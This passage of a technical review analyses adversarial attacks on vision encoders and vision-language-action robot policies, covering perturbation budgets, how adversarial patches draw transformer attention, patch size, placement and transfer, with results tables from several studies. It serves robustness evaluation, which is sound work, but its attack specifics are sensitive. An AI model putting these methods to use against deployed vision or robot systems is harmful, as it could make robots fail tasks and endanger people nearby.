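Pulfer and colleagues attacked the SigLIP encoder inside PaliGemma at three levels of distortion, with PSNR targets of 45, 40 and 35 dB (root mean squared changes of about 1.4, 2.6 and 4.5 brightness steps). CIDEr, which scores captions by their agreement with human-written ones, fell from 131.4 to 33.0, 16.4 and 3.6. The smallest distortion removed three-quarters of the score, so the steepest part of the curve must lie below 1.4 steps, where there are no measurements. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell more gradually, from 95.9% to 83.4%, 76.0% and 67.5%.

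The clearest recent example of a steep rise is *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which attacked OpenVLA, a model that uses DINOv2 and SigLIP as encoders and turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. The attack alters every camera frame to reduce the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features, taken after the layer that converts them for the language model. The failure rate, which is the share of simulated tasks the robot doesn't complete, was 23.5% without an attack.

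| ε | PGD steps | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 39.2% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 90.7% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 99.8% |
| 4/255 | 6 | 100% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 100% |

In their main sweep, Zhang and colleagues set the number of PGD steps equal to ε in units of 1/255, so the attack used more computation as the perturbation limit grew. The extra rows at 4/255 show that additional computation alone strengthened the attack by nine points. The result at 2/255, with only two steps, probably understates how effective perturbations of that size can be. A variant that gave more weight to the regions the encoder attends to reached 47.4% under the same limit, which confirms that the plain attack had missed better perturbations. The curve may also be steeper than one for single images, since errors can add up over the many frames of a task.

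In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) tested three older convolutional networks over a much wider range of ε, from 0.001 to 0.5 (a quarter of a brightness step to half the brightness range). Their tables give only the highest and lowest accuracy for each attack, so they are of little use for seeing how accuracy changes with ε. For a ResNet50 fine-tuned on CIFAR10, accuracy was 92.4% on clean images and between 49.4% and 23.2% under PGD.

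The lower figure is hard to believe as a measure of robustness. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Either PGD failed to find strong perturbations or the scale of ε was different. The results for random noise are just as puzzling, because accuracy never exceeded 51.2% at any strength, even though the weakest noise should have been almost harmless. This suggests a fault in the evaluation that is unrelated to the attack.

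### Why results at 8/255 often show only a floor

In the invented example, the attack at ε = 8/255 succeeds on 100% of images for encoder A and 95% for encoder B. Someone who tested only that value would conclude that the two are about equally weak. At 3/255, the attack succeeds on 58% of images for A and 3% for B. Once ε exceeds nearly every threshold, accuracy is close to zero for every encoder and no longer shows where the thresholds are.

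Published results show the same effect. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the small and medium DINOv2 models through the classification head, and both scored 0.0%, so the test could not show which was more robust. Larger perturbations can also hide differences between attacks. The four versions that Zhang and colleagues compared had failure rates between 38% and 47% at 2/255, and all four reached 100% at 8/255.

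This makes it hard to tell whether larger encoders are easier to attack. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, the smallest of three DINOv2 encoders did best, and its lead was wider under attack at 8/255 than on clean images. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small input changes into larger feature shifts. Accuracy at one ε can't establish this, because accuracy depends on the margins as well as the shifts. Pulfer and colleagues found that larger encoders did slightly better in image retrieval, where the largest DINOv2 kept a mean average precision of 7.4% on easy queries under attack and the smallest kept 0.6%. Both figures are so close to zero that the difference means little in practice.

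A test has to use a very small perturbation budget to keep encoders distinguishable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 frozen encoders with linear heads at ε = 0.375/255, less than a twentieth of the usual 8/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps and cannot hold such a small change, so this budget is more a measuring tool than a realistic attack on stored pictures.

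The main tests used an L2 limit of 0.25, again well under one brightness step per value if the attack spreads it evenly. The results depended heavily on the number of PGD steps. For one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the correct class scored highest on 60.1% of images after 10 steps, but on only 8.4% after 200. The same increase in steps lowered the figure for a small DINO encoder by only 2.0 percentage points, so a short attack can rank encoders incorrectly by robustness.

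Huang and colleagues trace the difference to the failure of the linear approximation. They compute g, the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, and from it the largest drop in margin that a linear model would predict. This is ε‖g‖₁ for an L∞ limit and ε‖g‖₂ for an L2 limit. They then express three quantities as multiples of that predicted drop:

- λ is the margin on the clean image.
- κ is the amount by which a single attack step falls short of the prediction.
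- ρ, which they call drift, is the further drop that the full PGD attack achieves beyond the single step.

The image is still classified correctly if λ + κ − 1 − ρ is above zero. For a perfectly linear encoder, κ and ρ would both be zero, so the attack would fail on any image with λ above 1. Suppose that λ = 2, κ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8 after 10 steps. The total is then 0.5, and the attack fails. If 200 steps raise ρ to 1.5, the total falls to −0.2 and the attack succeeds, even though ε is unchanged.

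In a subset of five encoders chosen to span a wide range, the median drift after 50 steps ran from 0.19 to 1.87. At the upper end, the later steps added nearly twice the drop that the linear model predicted. The proportional rule therefore explains fairly well why ε matters, but it can't be used to calculate an encoder's actual threshold, even at budgets far below one brightness step.

Drift also helps to identify encoders that seem much more robust in short tests than in long ones. Median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the survival that an encoder lost between 10 and 200 steps. Survival after 10 steps had a correlation of −0.006 with that loss, so it did not predict how much survival an encoder would lose in a longer test.

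A curve can also flatten because the attack is weak, not because the score has reached a true floor. For one encoder in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the score on a set of questions about images was 75.5 without an attack, 28.4 at ε = 4/255 and 26.3 at 8/255. A second attack setting brought the score to 0 at 8/255, so the first had not done all the damage possible at that ε.

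### Compression, brightness and other ordinary edits

Ordinary edits move embeddings too, but rarely in the directions that do the most harm. Liu and colleagues tested six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders on images altered with nine kinds of edit, each at several strengths. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for two of the encoders, averaged over the strengths. The CLIP model has no trained head and assigns each image the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's.

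| Edit | CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, linear head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 |

Liu and colleagues measured how much the embeddings moved by computing the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all edited versions of an image. As the radius grew, accuracy fell and the error in depth estimates rose, both roughly linearly. Frost effects had the largest radius on the depth images and raised the error from 0.35 to 0.47, while no other edit raised it by more than 0.04. A short stretch of an S-shaped curve also looks straight, so these fits don't support predictions about the much larger shifts that attacks cause.

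Encoder size had no consistent effect. Under these edits, the features of larger CLIP models generally moved more than those of smaller ones, whereas the features of the larger DINOv2 moved less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoders are generally not robust to common edits. That seems harsh for losses of at most 9.4 percentage points on ImageNet, since attacks cause larger losses. *Beyond Classification* (2025) confirms the contrast that Pulfer and colleagues found between ordinary edits and PGD on a small DINOv2.

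The size of the pixel changes can't explain the contrast. The Gaussian noise in the table had a standard deviation of 5 to 25 brightness steps and lowered CLIP's accuracy by 2.4 points. Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack was limited to a root mean squared change of about 2.6 steps, yet it lowered a CLIP model's accuracy from 56% to 0.03%. The models and test images differed, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

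Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's argument about linear models offers an explanation for why random noise does much less than an attack of the same size. If every pixel value receives independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the margin typically changes by about σ‖g‖₂, because most of the small effects cancel. An attack that moves every value by σ in the worst direction changes the margin by σ‖g‖₁. If the entries of the gradient g have equal magnitudes, the attack's effect is √150,528 ≈ 388 times as large. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 brightness steps would then typically change the margin no more than an attack of less than a tenth of a step. Real gradients are uneven, so the ratio is smaller, but it is still very large. In the robot experiments, random noise at 8/255 left the failure rate at 23.9%, almost the same as with clean images, while the attack at that strength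 made every task fail.

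## How a patch affects the rest of the image, and how much area it needs

A whole-image perturbation reaches every part of the encoder's input, while a patch leaves most of the image unchanged. The patch's effect must therefore either spread to features that describe the rest of the image or carry a large weight in the final embedding. Convolutional networks and transformers differ in how this happens, which affects how large a patch has to be.

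### Receptive fields and pooling

In a convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 filter, each output cell depends on a 3 × 3 block of input cells. After n such layers, a cell depends on a block 2n + 1 cells wide, called its receptive field, so one altered pixel can affect cells up to n positions away. Layers that shrink the grid widen the receptive field further. By the last layer of a deep ResNet, which reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid, a cell's receptive field can cover the entire image.

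A cell doesn't respond equally to everything in its receptive field, though. In one dimension, two layers with filters three cells wide connect an output cell to five neighboring inputs, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to it, in order. If all the filter weights are equal, the middle input has three times as much influence as the inputs at the ends. With more layers, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve, so a small patch tends to change a few nearby cells a lot and distant cells very little.

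The network then usually averages the N cells of its last grid into one embedding. If the patch changes k of them,

change in the average ≤ (k / N) × largest change in any one cell

If a patch changes 4 of 49 cells, the factor is 8.2%, and a change of length 20 in each of those four cells can move the embedding by at most 1.6. That may still be enough to change the answer, so this limit doesn't make convolutional networks safe. But each cell's weight in the average stays at 1/N whatever the patch contains, so to move the embedding further, an attacker has to produce larger changes within cells or reach more of them.

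### How a patch can raise its own weight in a transformer

Attention has no fixed weights of this kind. In each attention layer, token i collects information from all the tokens as a weighted sum:

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

The value vector vⱼ is what token j passes on, and αᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that token j receives. The score zᵢⱼ is the dot product of token i's query vector and token j's key vector, divided by the square root of their dimension. The network computes all these vectors from the tokens. An attacker who controls the pixels in one square of the image therefore influences both what that square's token passes on and how much attention it receives.

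Suppose an image has 196 tokens and all the scores are equal, so each token gets 1/196 of the attention, or 0.5%. If a patch covers m squares and raises their scores by s, its share becomes

m·eˢ / (m·eˢ + 196 − m)

One token takes half the attention when eˢ = 195, or s ≈ 5.3. Nine tokens together take half when eˢ = 187/9, or s ≈ 3.0 each.

| Tokens covered | Share of the image | Score increase needed for half the attention | Share of attention if scores rise by 3 |
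|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.3 | 9% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.9 | 30% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 3.0 | 49% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.2 | 70% |
| 49 | 25.0% | 1.1 | 87% |

Area and strength can therefore substitute for each other. Doubling the area of a small patch lowers the score increase it needs by about 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2. Only the patch's share of the image matters here, because an encoder that cuts the same picture into smaller squares has more tokens both under the patch and outside it.

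If the patch's share of the attention is a, the weighted sum moves by roughly a times the difference between the patch's values and the average of the others. The same formula applies to pooling, but there the patch's area determines its share. Nine of 196 cells would have 4.6% of the weight in an average, while nine of 196 tokens with attention scores raised by 3 have 49%.

In real networks, scores on a clean image are far from equal, and each layer has several sets of queries and keys. The layer also adds the weighted sum to the token's old vector, so a patch that takes half the attention doesn't replace half the token. The attacker can change the scores only by changing pixels. With keys of 64 numbers, the network divides the dot product by 8, so raising a score by 5.3 requires raising the dot product by about 42. One key also has to match the queries of many different tokens, which is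 possible only to the extent that those queries point in similar directions. If it does match them, the other tokens carry some of the patch's content into the next layer, and the effect can build up over later layers.

### Random damage and adversarial patches

If this account is right, a transformer should cope well with damage that doesn't raise any scores, and badly with a patch optimised to raise them. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) tested both predictions in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They compared ResNet50 with DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size, and trained both on ImageNet with the same settings. On clean images, ResNet50 reached 78.8% accuracy and DeiT-small reached 79.9%.

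To test natural damage, they applied 15 common corruptions at the highest severity to randomly chosen squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which match the transformer's input patches. To test the attack, they replaced one to four squares with content optimised separately for each image, with no limit on perturbation strength. The fooling rate in the table is the share of images that the tested model then misclassified, among those both models had originally classified correctly.

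| Squares altered | Share of the image | ResNet50 (%) | DeiT-small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, natural | 16% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 96, natural | 49% | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| 160, natural | 82% | 43.4 | 22.1 |
| 196, natural | 100% | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| 1, adversarial | 0.5% | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2, adversarial | 1.0% | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 3, adversarial | 1.5% | 77.1 | 99.9 |
| 4, adversarial | 2.0% | 87.2 | 100 |

The transformer was more robust than the other model in every row with natural damage, but less robust in every row with an attack. A single adversarial square caused it to misclassify images more often than severe corruption of the whole picture did. Two smaller models, ResNet18 and DeiT-tiny, showed the same pattern.

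The area a patch needs depends on the aim of the attack as well as the architecture. A patch large enough to cause some error can be far too small to cause a particular one. When the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class with one square, the success rates fell to 7.4% for ResNet50 and 24.9% for DeiT-small.

### How much of the difference attention explains

Gu and colleagues attribute the transformer's weakness to attention, and several of their results support this. Attention maps for DeiT show that attention shifts away from naturally damaged squares and towards adversarial ones. They also measured how strongly the correct class's score depended on each pixel. A one-square patch accounted for 2.0% of the total on DeiT-small, about four times its share of the area, and 0.4% on ResNet50, slightly less than its share.

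Comparisons with other architectures are more persuasive than the maps. MLP-Mixer cuts images into squares like a vision transformer but mixes them without attention, and one adversarial square fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet50. Swin, a transformer whose tokens attend only to a local window, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks. So the weakness seems to come from attention across the whole image rather than from cutting the image into squares.

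Their analysis also suggests that nearly all of the attention shifts to the attacked token, but the measurements don't establish this. A 2% share of the gradient doesn't measure attention, and it doesn't indicate a total shift either. An attack on an image with a small margin may need only a modest shift in attention.

A second early study, *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), attacked attention directly. Its attack picks the square that other tokens attend to most and optimises the contents both to cause an error and to draw more attention. With one square altered, accuracy fell to 6.3% for DeiT-S (the same architecture as DeiT-small) and 24.0% for ResNet-50. With two squares it fell to 0.2% and 6.7%. (These figures come from a version without the attention objective, which Fu and colleagues used to compare ways of choosing the square.)

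For the larger DeiT-B, adding the attention objective lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%. That drop is surprisingly small if capturing attention is the main source of damage. An attack aimed only at causing errors may already learn to draw attention because doing so is effective, or much of the damage may come from what the token passes on. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

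The difference between architectures is also smaller for larger models. Without the attention objective, one square left DeiT-B with 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-152 with 22.6%, but with two squares DeiT-B was again clearly worse, at 1.3% against 7.4%.

Both studies tested small classifiers trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. Encoders such as DINOv2 use the same attention formula, but their queries and keys may not be equally easy to exploit. The two studies' results also differ considerably. In the second study, one square at a random position reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.4%, so it fooled the model on about nine in ten of the images that such a model normally classifies correctly. In the first study, a patch of the same size fooled the model on 61.5%. The studies used different optimisers and differently trained models, and either difference could produce a gap of this size.

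### Trading area against strength

The attention formula implies that a patch can compensate for a weak perturbation by covering more area. Gu and colleagues tested this by enlarging the patch while keeping the perturbation barely visible, with a limit printed as 8/225 (presumably meaning 8/255).

| Side of the region (pixels) | Share of the image | ResNet50 fooled (%) | DeiT-small fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
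| 16 | 0.5% | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 2.0% | 20.9 | 38.7 |
| 112 | 25% | 98.3 | 100 |
| 224 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

Increasing the patch's side from 16 to 32 pixels quadruples its area but multiplies the fooling rate by about seven on ResNet50 and nine on DeiT-small. When the patch covers a quarter of the image, both models fail almost completely, so covering the rest adds almost nothing at this strength. The fooling rate must pass through its middle values somewhere between 2% and 25% of the image area, but there are no measurements in that range.

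On DeiT-small, removing the strength limit on a single square raised the fooling rate from 4.1% to 61.5%. Keeping the limit but enlarging the region to four squares raised it to 38.7%. If the unlimited patch altered each value by half the brightness range, its total change (L1 size) was 384, compared with at most 96 for the faint 32-pixel region. Under that assumption, the larger region caused 63% as many errors with at most a quarter of the total change.

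Fu and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they limited the perturbation's strength inside one or more squares. The table shows accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a more effective attack.

| Strength limit | DeiT-S, one square (%) | DeiT-S, four squares (%) | ResNet-50, one square (%) | ResNet-50, four squares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8 | 28.3 | 51.2 | 15.0 |
| 16/255 | 60.6 | 7.3 | 43.7 | 5.9 |
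| 32/255 | 45.8 | 0.6 | 35.2 | 2.4 |
| 128/255 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| None | 6.3 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 |

Four squares at 8/255 have the same maximum L1 size as one square at 32/255, and half the L2 size. The four fainter squares still reduced accuracy much more, to 28.3% instead of 45.8% for DeiT-S and to 15.0% instead of 35.2% for ResNet-50. Part of the advantage may come from position, since the four squares could lie in four different places, each chosen for its influence, which wouldn't be possible with a single block of the same total area.

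Making a patch stronger also brings diminishing returns sooner on the convolutional network. Raising the perturbation limit on one square from 32/255 to the maximum lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 11 points, but DeiT-S's by 40. This fits the two mechanisms, since a stronger patch can keep increasing its share of attention, whereas the average in a ResNet gives the affected cells a fixed weight.

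Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks against weak patches and less robust against strong ones. The top row of the table seems to confirm the claim about weak patches, but the faint-region experiment contradicts it. In that experiment, DeiT-small was fooled more often than ResNet50 at 8/255 for every size at which the two differed. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the faint-region experiment used networks trained the same way, while *Patch-Fool* used the official versions, which had been trained differently. Training choices can matter a lot. In a small test on CIFAR10, Gu and colleagues raised the fooling rate of a ResNet18 from 51.3% to 71.1% just by adding a different normalisation method. The claim that transformers are weaker against strong, concentrated patches is better supported, because both *Patch-Fool* and the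 faint-region experiment found this.

### The same number of pixels, concentrated or scattered

"Patch area" normally means one filled block, but an attacker could scatter the same number of altered pixels. In one experiment, *Patch-Fool* fixes the number at 0.5% of the image, about 250 pixels, and varies how many squares may contain them. The settings range from a single square that the pixels almost fill to so many squares that each has little more than one altered pixel on average. The table again shows accuracy under attack.

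| Squares that may contain altered pixels | DeiT-S (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| All 196 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Scattering the altered pixels helps the attacker much more against ResNet-50 than against DeiT-S. In the ResNet, pixels in different places affect different cells of the last grid, so k/N grows even though the number of altered pixels stays the same. On DeiT-S, the attack improves until the pixels occupy about 16 squares and then gets slightly worse, presumably because one or two altered pixels can't change a whole token much. With 0.05% of the pixels altered (about 25), DeiT-S kept 65% to 69% accuracy across the arrangements, while ResNet-50 fell to between 39% and 57%.

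The concentrated case applies to a printed sticker. An attacker who can edit the image file can also scatter the changes, which would work better against a convolutional encoder.

### Where the patch sits

Gu and colleagues found that a single adversarial square fooled the ResNets most often near the centre of the image, while its success rate on the DeiT models was similar at every position. The ResNet pattern could have arisen because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle, so they repeated the test on pictures with the subject in a corner. The centre was still the most effective position on the ResNets. On DeiT, success rates remained similar across positions when all the pictures had a central subject.

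One possible reason is that convolution gives central pixels many more paths to the output than pixels near the edge. In a 3 × 3 layer, an interior pixel feeds nine output cells, while a corner pixel feeds only four, and the difference grows over many layers. Global attention doesn't depend on distance, so it doesn't have this edge effect.

The *Patch-Fool* results are consistent with this. Choosing the most influential square instead of a random one lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.6% to 24.0% and ResNet-152's from 32.1% to 22.6%. It lowered DeiT-S's accuracy by only about one point and DeiT-B's by less than three. Keeping stickers away from the main object would therefore give a transformer little protection. It might help a convolutional encoder somewhat, but both ResNets classified only about a third of the images correctly even when the square was placed at random.

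### Alignment with the token grid

A patch's alignment with the token grid also matters to a transformer. If a 16 × 16 patch exactly fills one square of the grid, the attacker controls everything that goes into that token. If the patch is shifted 8 pixels right and 8 pixels down, it covers a quarter of each of four squares, and the original picture supplies the other three-quarters of each token.

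Alignment helps an attack but is not essential. When patches were placed at random positions and optimised there, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, which was still higher than the 30.6% for aligned square patches on ResNet50.

Moving a patch after it has been optimised weakens it much more. Gu and colleagues optimised patches for one position and then shifted them without further changes. The table gives the resulting fooling rates.

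| Shift in one direction | ResNet50 (%) | DeiT-small (%) | DeiT-tiny (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06 | 0.27 | 2.54 |
| 16 pixels (one square) | 0.31 | 8.43 | 29.15 |
| 32 pixels (two squares) | 0.48 | 4.26 | 18.19 |

On the transformers, shifting the patch by a whole square weakened the attack much less than shifting it by one pixel, because the same content again filled one token. The paper calls patches shifted in this way "highly effective", but this overstates the result, since the rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% at the original position to 8.4%. The effect of much larger patches, 112 pixels wide, also depended on the grid. On DeiT-small they fooled 34.5% of images after a shift of 16 pixels and 5.3% after a shift of 4.

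These patches were also specific to one image. A one-square patch made for one image fooled DeiT-small on only 2.1% of other images. A patch covering half a percent of the image can therefore be enough for an attacker who edits a known file, but almost useless to one who wants to print a single sticker. To make such a sticker, the attacker has to optimise one patch over many images and positions. Zhou and colleagues optimised their 3% patches over many images.

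A larger patch depends less on exact placement. In an encoder that divides the image into 14-pixel squares, a 50 × 50 patch fully covers between four and nine squares wherever it lands, while a 16 × 16 patch covers one at most. This may explain some of the benefit of a larger area in physical attacks, in addition to the patch's larger share of attention.

### Area curves on robot policies

Recent measurements of patch area come mainly from robot-control models built on large pre-trained encoders. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed one universal patch on OpenVLA and applied it to OpenVLA-OFT, a set of faster and more accurate models fine-tuned from OpenVLA. The attacker had no access to the fine-tuned models. The tests used LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, and the table shows the percentage of tasks the robot completed.

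| Task suite | No patch | 3% patch | 5% patch | 7% patch | 10% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98 | 79 | 69 | 28 | 41 |
| Object | 98 | 86 | 74 | 78 | 6 |
| Goal | 98 | 88 | 76 | 35 | 35 |
| Long | 94 | 66 | 27 | 15 | 1 |
| Average | 97.00 | 79.75 | 61.50 | 39.00 | 20.75 |

As the patch grows from 3% to 7% of the image, average success falls by about ten percentage points for each additional percent of the image covered, and from 7% to 10% it falls by about six. Lu and colleagues describe the policy as almost completely disabled at 7% and 10%, but it still completed 39% of tasks at 7%.

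Results for the individual suites are less regular. Success on the Object tasks rose slightly from 5% to 7% and then collapsed, while success on the Spatial tasks rose from 28% to 41% when the patch grew from 7% to 10%. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so its standard error is up to five points. Chance could easily explain the small rise on the Object tasks, but only just explains the larger one on the Spatial tasks. The optimiser probably contributed too, since it makes a new patch for each size and some patches work better than others.

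Performance fell most on the Long tasks, which require several steps in sequence, at patch areas of 3% and 5%. A patch that only occasionally causes a wrong movement has more chances to cause a long task to fail, so the area needed depends on how long the robot must work without a serious mistake.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) also varied patch area in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, using a feature attack. All three policies they tested failed more often as the patch grew from 2% to 4%, 8% and 10% of the image. Their attention maps also suggest that the patch's effect on attention extends beyond the visual encoder. With a patch in the top left corner, the words of the instruction attended mostly to that corner in both the first and last layers of OpenVLA's language model. A corner patch of random noise did not have this effect.

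### Some of the damage comes from covering the view

Any object in front of a camera hides part of the scene or looks unfamiliar, so an adversarial patch should be compared with a non-adversarial patch of the same size. In tests by Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 25% of tasks with a clear view, 47% with a 5% patch of random noise and 100% with the adversarial patch. Nearly a third of the increase therefore occurred without any optimisation of the patch. Lu and colleagues found that random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%, which suggests that placement and the details of the noise matter.

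*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a different control, an ordinary-looking patch without adversarial content. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with the harmless one. An older attack method, adapted for an attacker who sees only the robot's movements, raised the failure rate to 42.3%, well above the rate with no patch but barely above the rate with the harmless patch. Han and colleagues' own method reached 86.0% under the same restriction, which occlusion can't explain.

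A larger patch gives the attacker more control and also hides more of the scene, so a curve of failure against patch area combines two effects. Separating them requires testing a harmless patch at every size, and the curve from 3% to 10% lacks these controls. Lu and colleagues tested random noise, but only at one size and on a different model.

### Is there a general area threshold?

Other results with the same policies contradict any simple rule the curve might suggest, such as that patches below 3% are fairly safe and patches above 7% are dangerous. Lu and colleagues took 5% patches computed on an OpenVLA model trained on real-world data and applied them to several policies. The policy π0 differs from OpenVLA in architecture and training data, and produces its movements by gradually removing noise from a random sequence.

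| Policy attacked | Failure without patch (%) | Failure with a 5% patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 97.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 1.75 | 59.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 3.0 | 38.5 |
| π0 | 8.0 | 16.5 |

With patches of the same area, the attack nearly always succeeded against one policy and raised another's failure rate by 8.5 points. The more a policy differed from the model the attacker used to compute the patch, the less effective a patch of that area was.

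A smaller patch can be more effective if the attacker has access to more of the model. Xu and colleagues used π0's own encoder and put a separate 5% patch in each of its two camera views, which raised its failure rate from 15% to 46%. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) used gradients from the whole of π0 and needed only one patch, covering about 2% of the robot's wrist-camera view. Across the four LIBERO suites, this patch made π0 fail an average of 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

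The position of that patch probably helped. Tae and Lee place it on the gripper, which moves with the wrist camera, so the patch always occupies the same part of the image. This avoids the changes in position and alignment that weaken a patch lying on a table. But the choice of objective mattered at least as much. Patches of the same size and position succeeded almost every time when the attack targeted an early stage of the movement calculation, but almost never when it targeted a late one. Testing the same patch area with a poor objective would have made π0 look robust.

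Theory doesn't suggest a universal threshold either. In the attention formula, the patch's share of attention changes smoothly with its area. The area at which that share reaches one half depends on how high the patch can push its scores, and an image with a small margin may fail long before that point. A curve can have a steep section when many images or tasks have similar margins, as with the S-shaped curves for ε.

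Attacks generally seem to become more effective as patch area increases, at least on average over many trials. This held for ResNets, DeiT models and the robot policies, whether the limit on strength was tight or absent. The smallest dangerous area depends on the combination of encoder, task, attack objective and attacker's knowledge. For the attacks with the best access, it was around 0.5% of the image for a classifier and no more than 2% of one camera view for π0. The failure of a 5% patch to transfer is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand small patches.

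## Patches and whole-image perturbations tested on the same encoders

Zhou and colleagues tested both patches and faint changes to the whole image on the same encoders, using 224 combinations of encoder, attacker's images and downstream task for each kind of attack. Curves that plot results against patch area can't show which kind is more dangerous, because they cover only patches.

### One pattern for every image

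Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a generator network that turns a fixed list of random numbers into a single pattern. The attacker either adds this pattern to every image as a perturbation or pastes it into the bottom right corner as a patch. The generator learns by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

total = 1 × feature loss + 5 × high-frequency loss + 1 × quality loss

The feature loss falls as an attacked image's embedding moves away from that of the original and towards those of other images. The high-frequency loss uses a filter to extract fine detail, such as edges and texture, from both versions of the image, and falls as the two sets of detail become more different. Zhou and colleagues argue that networks rely heavily on texture, so changing it gives the attacker some of the guidance that class labels would normally provide. The quality loss opposes the other two because it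 grows with the L2 size of the change. Zhou and colleagues found that the attack became weaker when they removed the high-frequency loss or replaced the generator with direct optimisation.

(The printed algorithm clips the pattern to ε before it becomes either a perturbation or a patch. Read literally, this would make every patch almost black. The text describes ε as the budget of the perturbation only, so the patch presumably had no such limit.)

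The attack targeted ResNet18 encoders trained with fourteen methods, including DINO, SimCLR and two versions of MoCo. Only SupCon, a contrastive method, uses labels. For each method, one encoder was pre-trained on ImageNet and another on CIFAR10. The downstream tasks were CIFAR10 and STL10 (each with ten classes of everyday objects and animals), GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs) and 100 classes from ImageNet. The attacker trained the pattern on CIFAR10 or ImageNet images, limiting the perturbation to ε = 10/255 and the patch to 3% of the image.

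All images were 64 × 64 pixels, so the patch was about 11 × 11. A standard ResNet reduces an image of this size to a final 2 × 2 grid and averages the four cells to form the embedding, so even a small patch can strongly affect a quarter of that average. At 224 × 224 pixels the final grid has 49 cells, and a patch covering the same share of the image might have less effect.

### Classification results

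On the ImageNet encoders, the patch had a higher average success rate across tasks than the perturbation for every training method, at 91% to 95% compared with 67% to 83%. When Zhou and colleagues trained the patterns on STL10 or GTSRB pictures instead, the perturbation's averages fell to between 62% and 73%, but the patch's hardly changed.

The results were less uniform for the CIFAR10 encoders. The patch still had the higher average for eleven methods, but the perturbation did better on the other three.

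| Training method (CIFAR10 encoder) | Perturbation (%) | Patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 88.4 | 81.9 |
| VIbCReg | 82.7 | 77.7 |
| NNCLR | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| ReSSL | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| SimCLR | 66.7 | 93.6 |
| MoCo v2+ | 61.0 | 91.1 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. When the encoder's training data, the attacker's images and the downstream task all came from CIFAR10, the perturbation beat the patch on nine of the fourteen encoders. When only the downstream task was changed to STL10, the perturbation beat the patch on just one. For SimCLR, the perturbation's success rate fell from 57% to 30%, while the patch's stayed at about 90%. The perturbation's success therefore seems to depend more than the patch's on how closely the victim's images resemble the attacker's.

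The rankings of training methods are even less stable. Zhou and colleagues describe MoCo and SimCLR as more robust and SupCon as one of the weaker methods, which is correct for perturbations on the CIFAR10 encoders. But SimCLR was one of the two CIFAR10 encoders most vulnerable to patches, and SupCon was the most robust to perturbations among the ImageNet encoders.

### Why patch success stops near 90% on ten classes

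The patch's success rates on the ImageNet encoders closely follow the number of classes. The table shows the average rates over the fourteen encoders for patterns trained on CIFAR10 images. The third column gives the success rate expected if every attacked image received the same label and all classes were equally common.

| Downstream task | Classes | All images in one class (%) | Perturbation (%) | Patch (%) |
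|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 90 | 80.1 | 89.9 |
| STL10 | 10 | 90 | 56.7 | 89.1 |
| GTSRB | 43 | about 98 | 71.9 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 99 | 73.6 | 98.7 |

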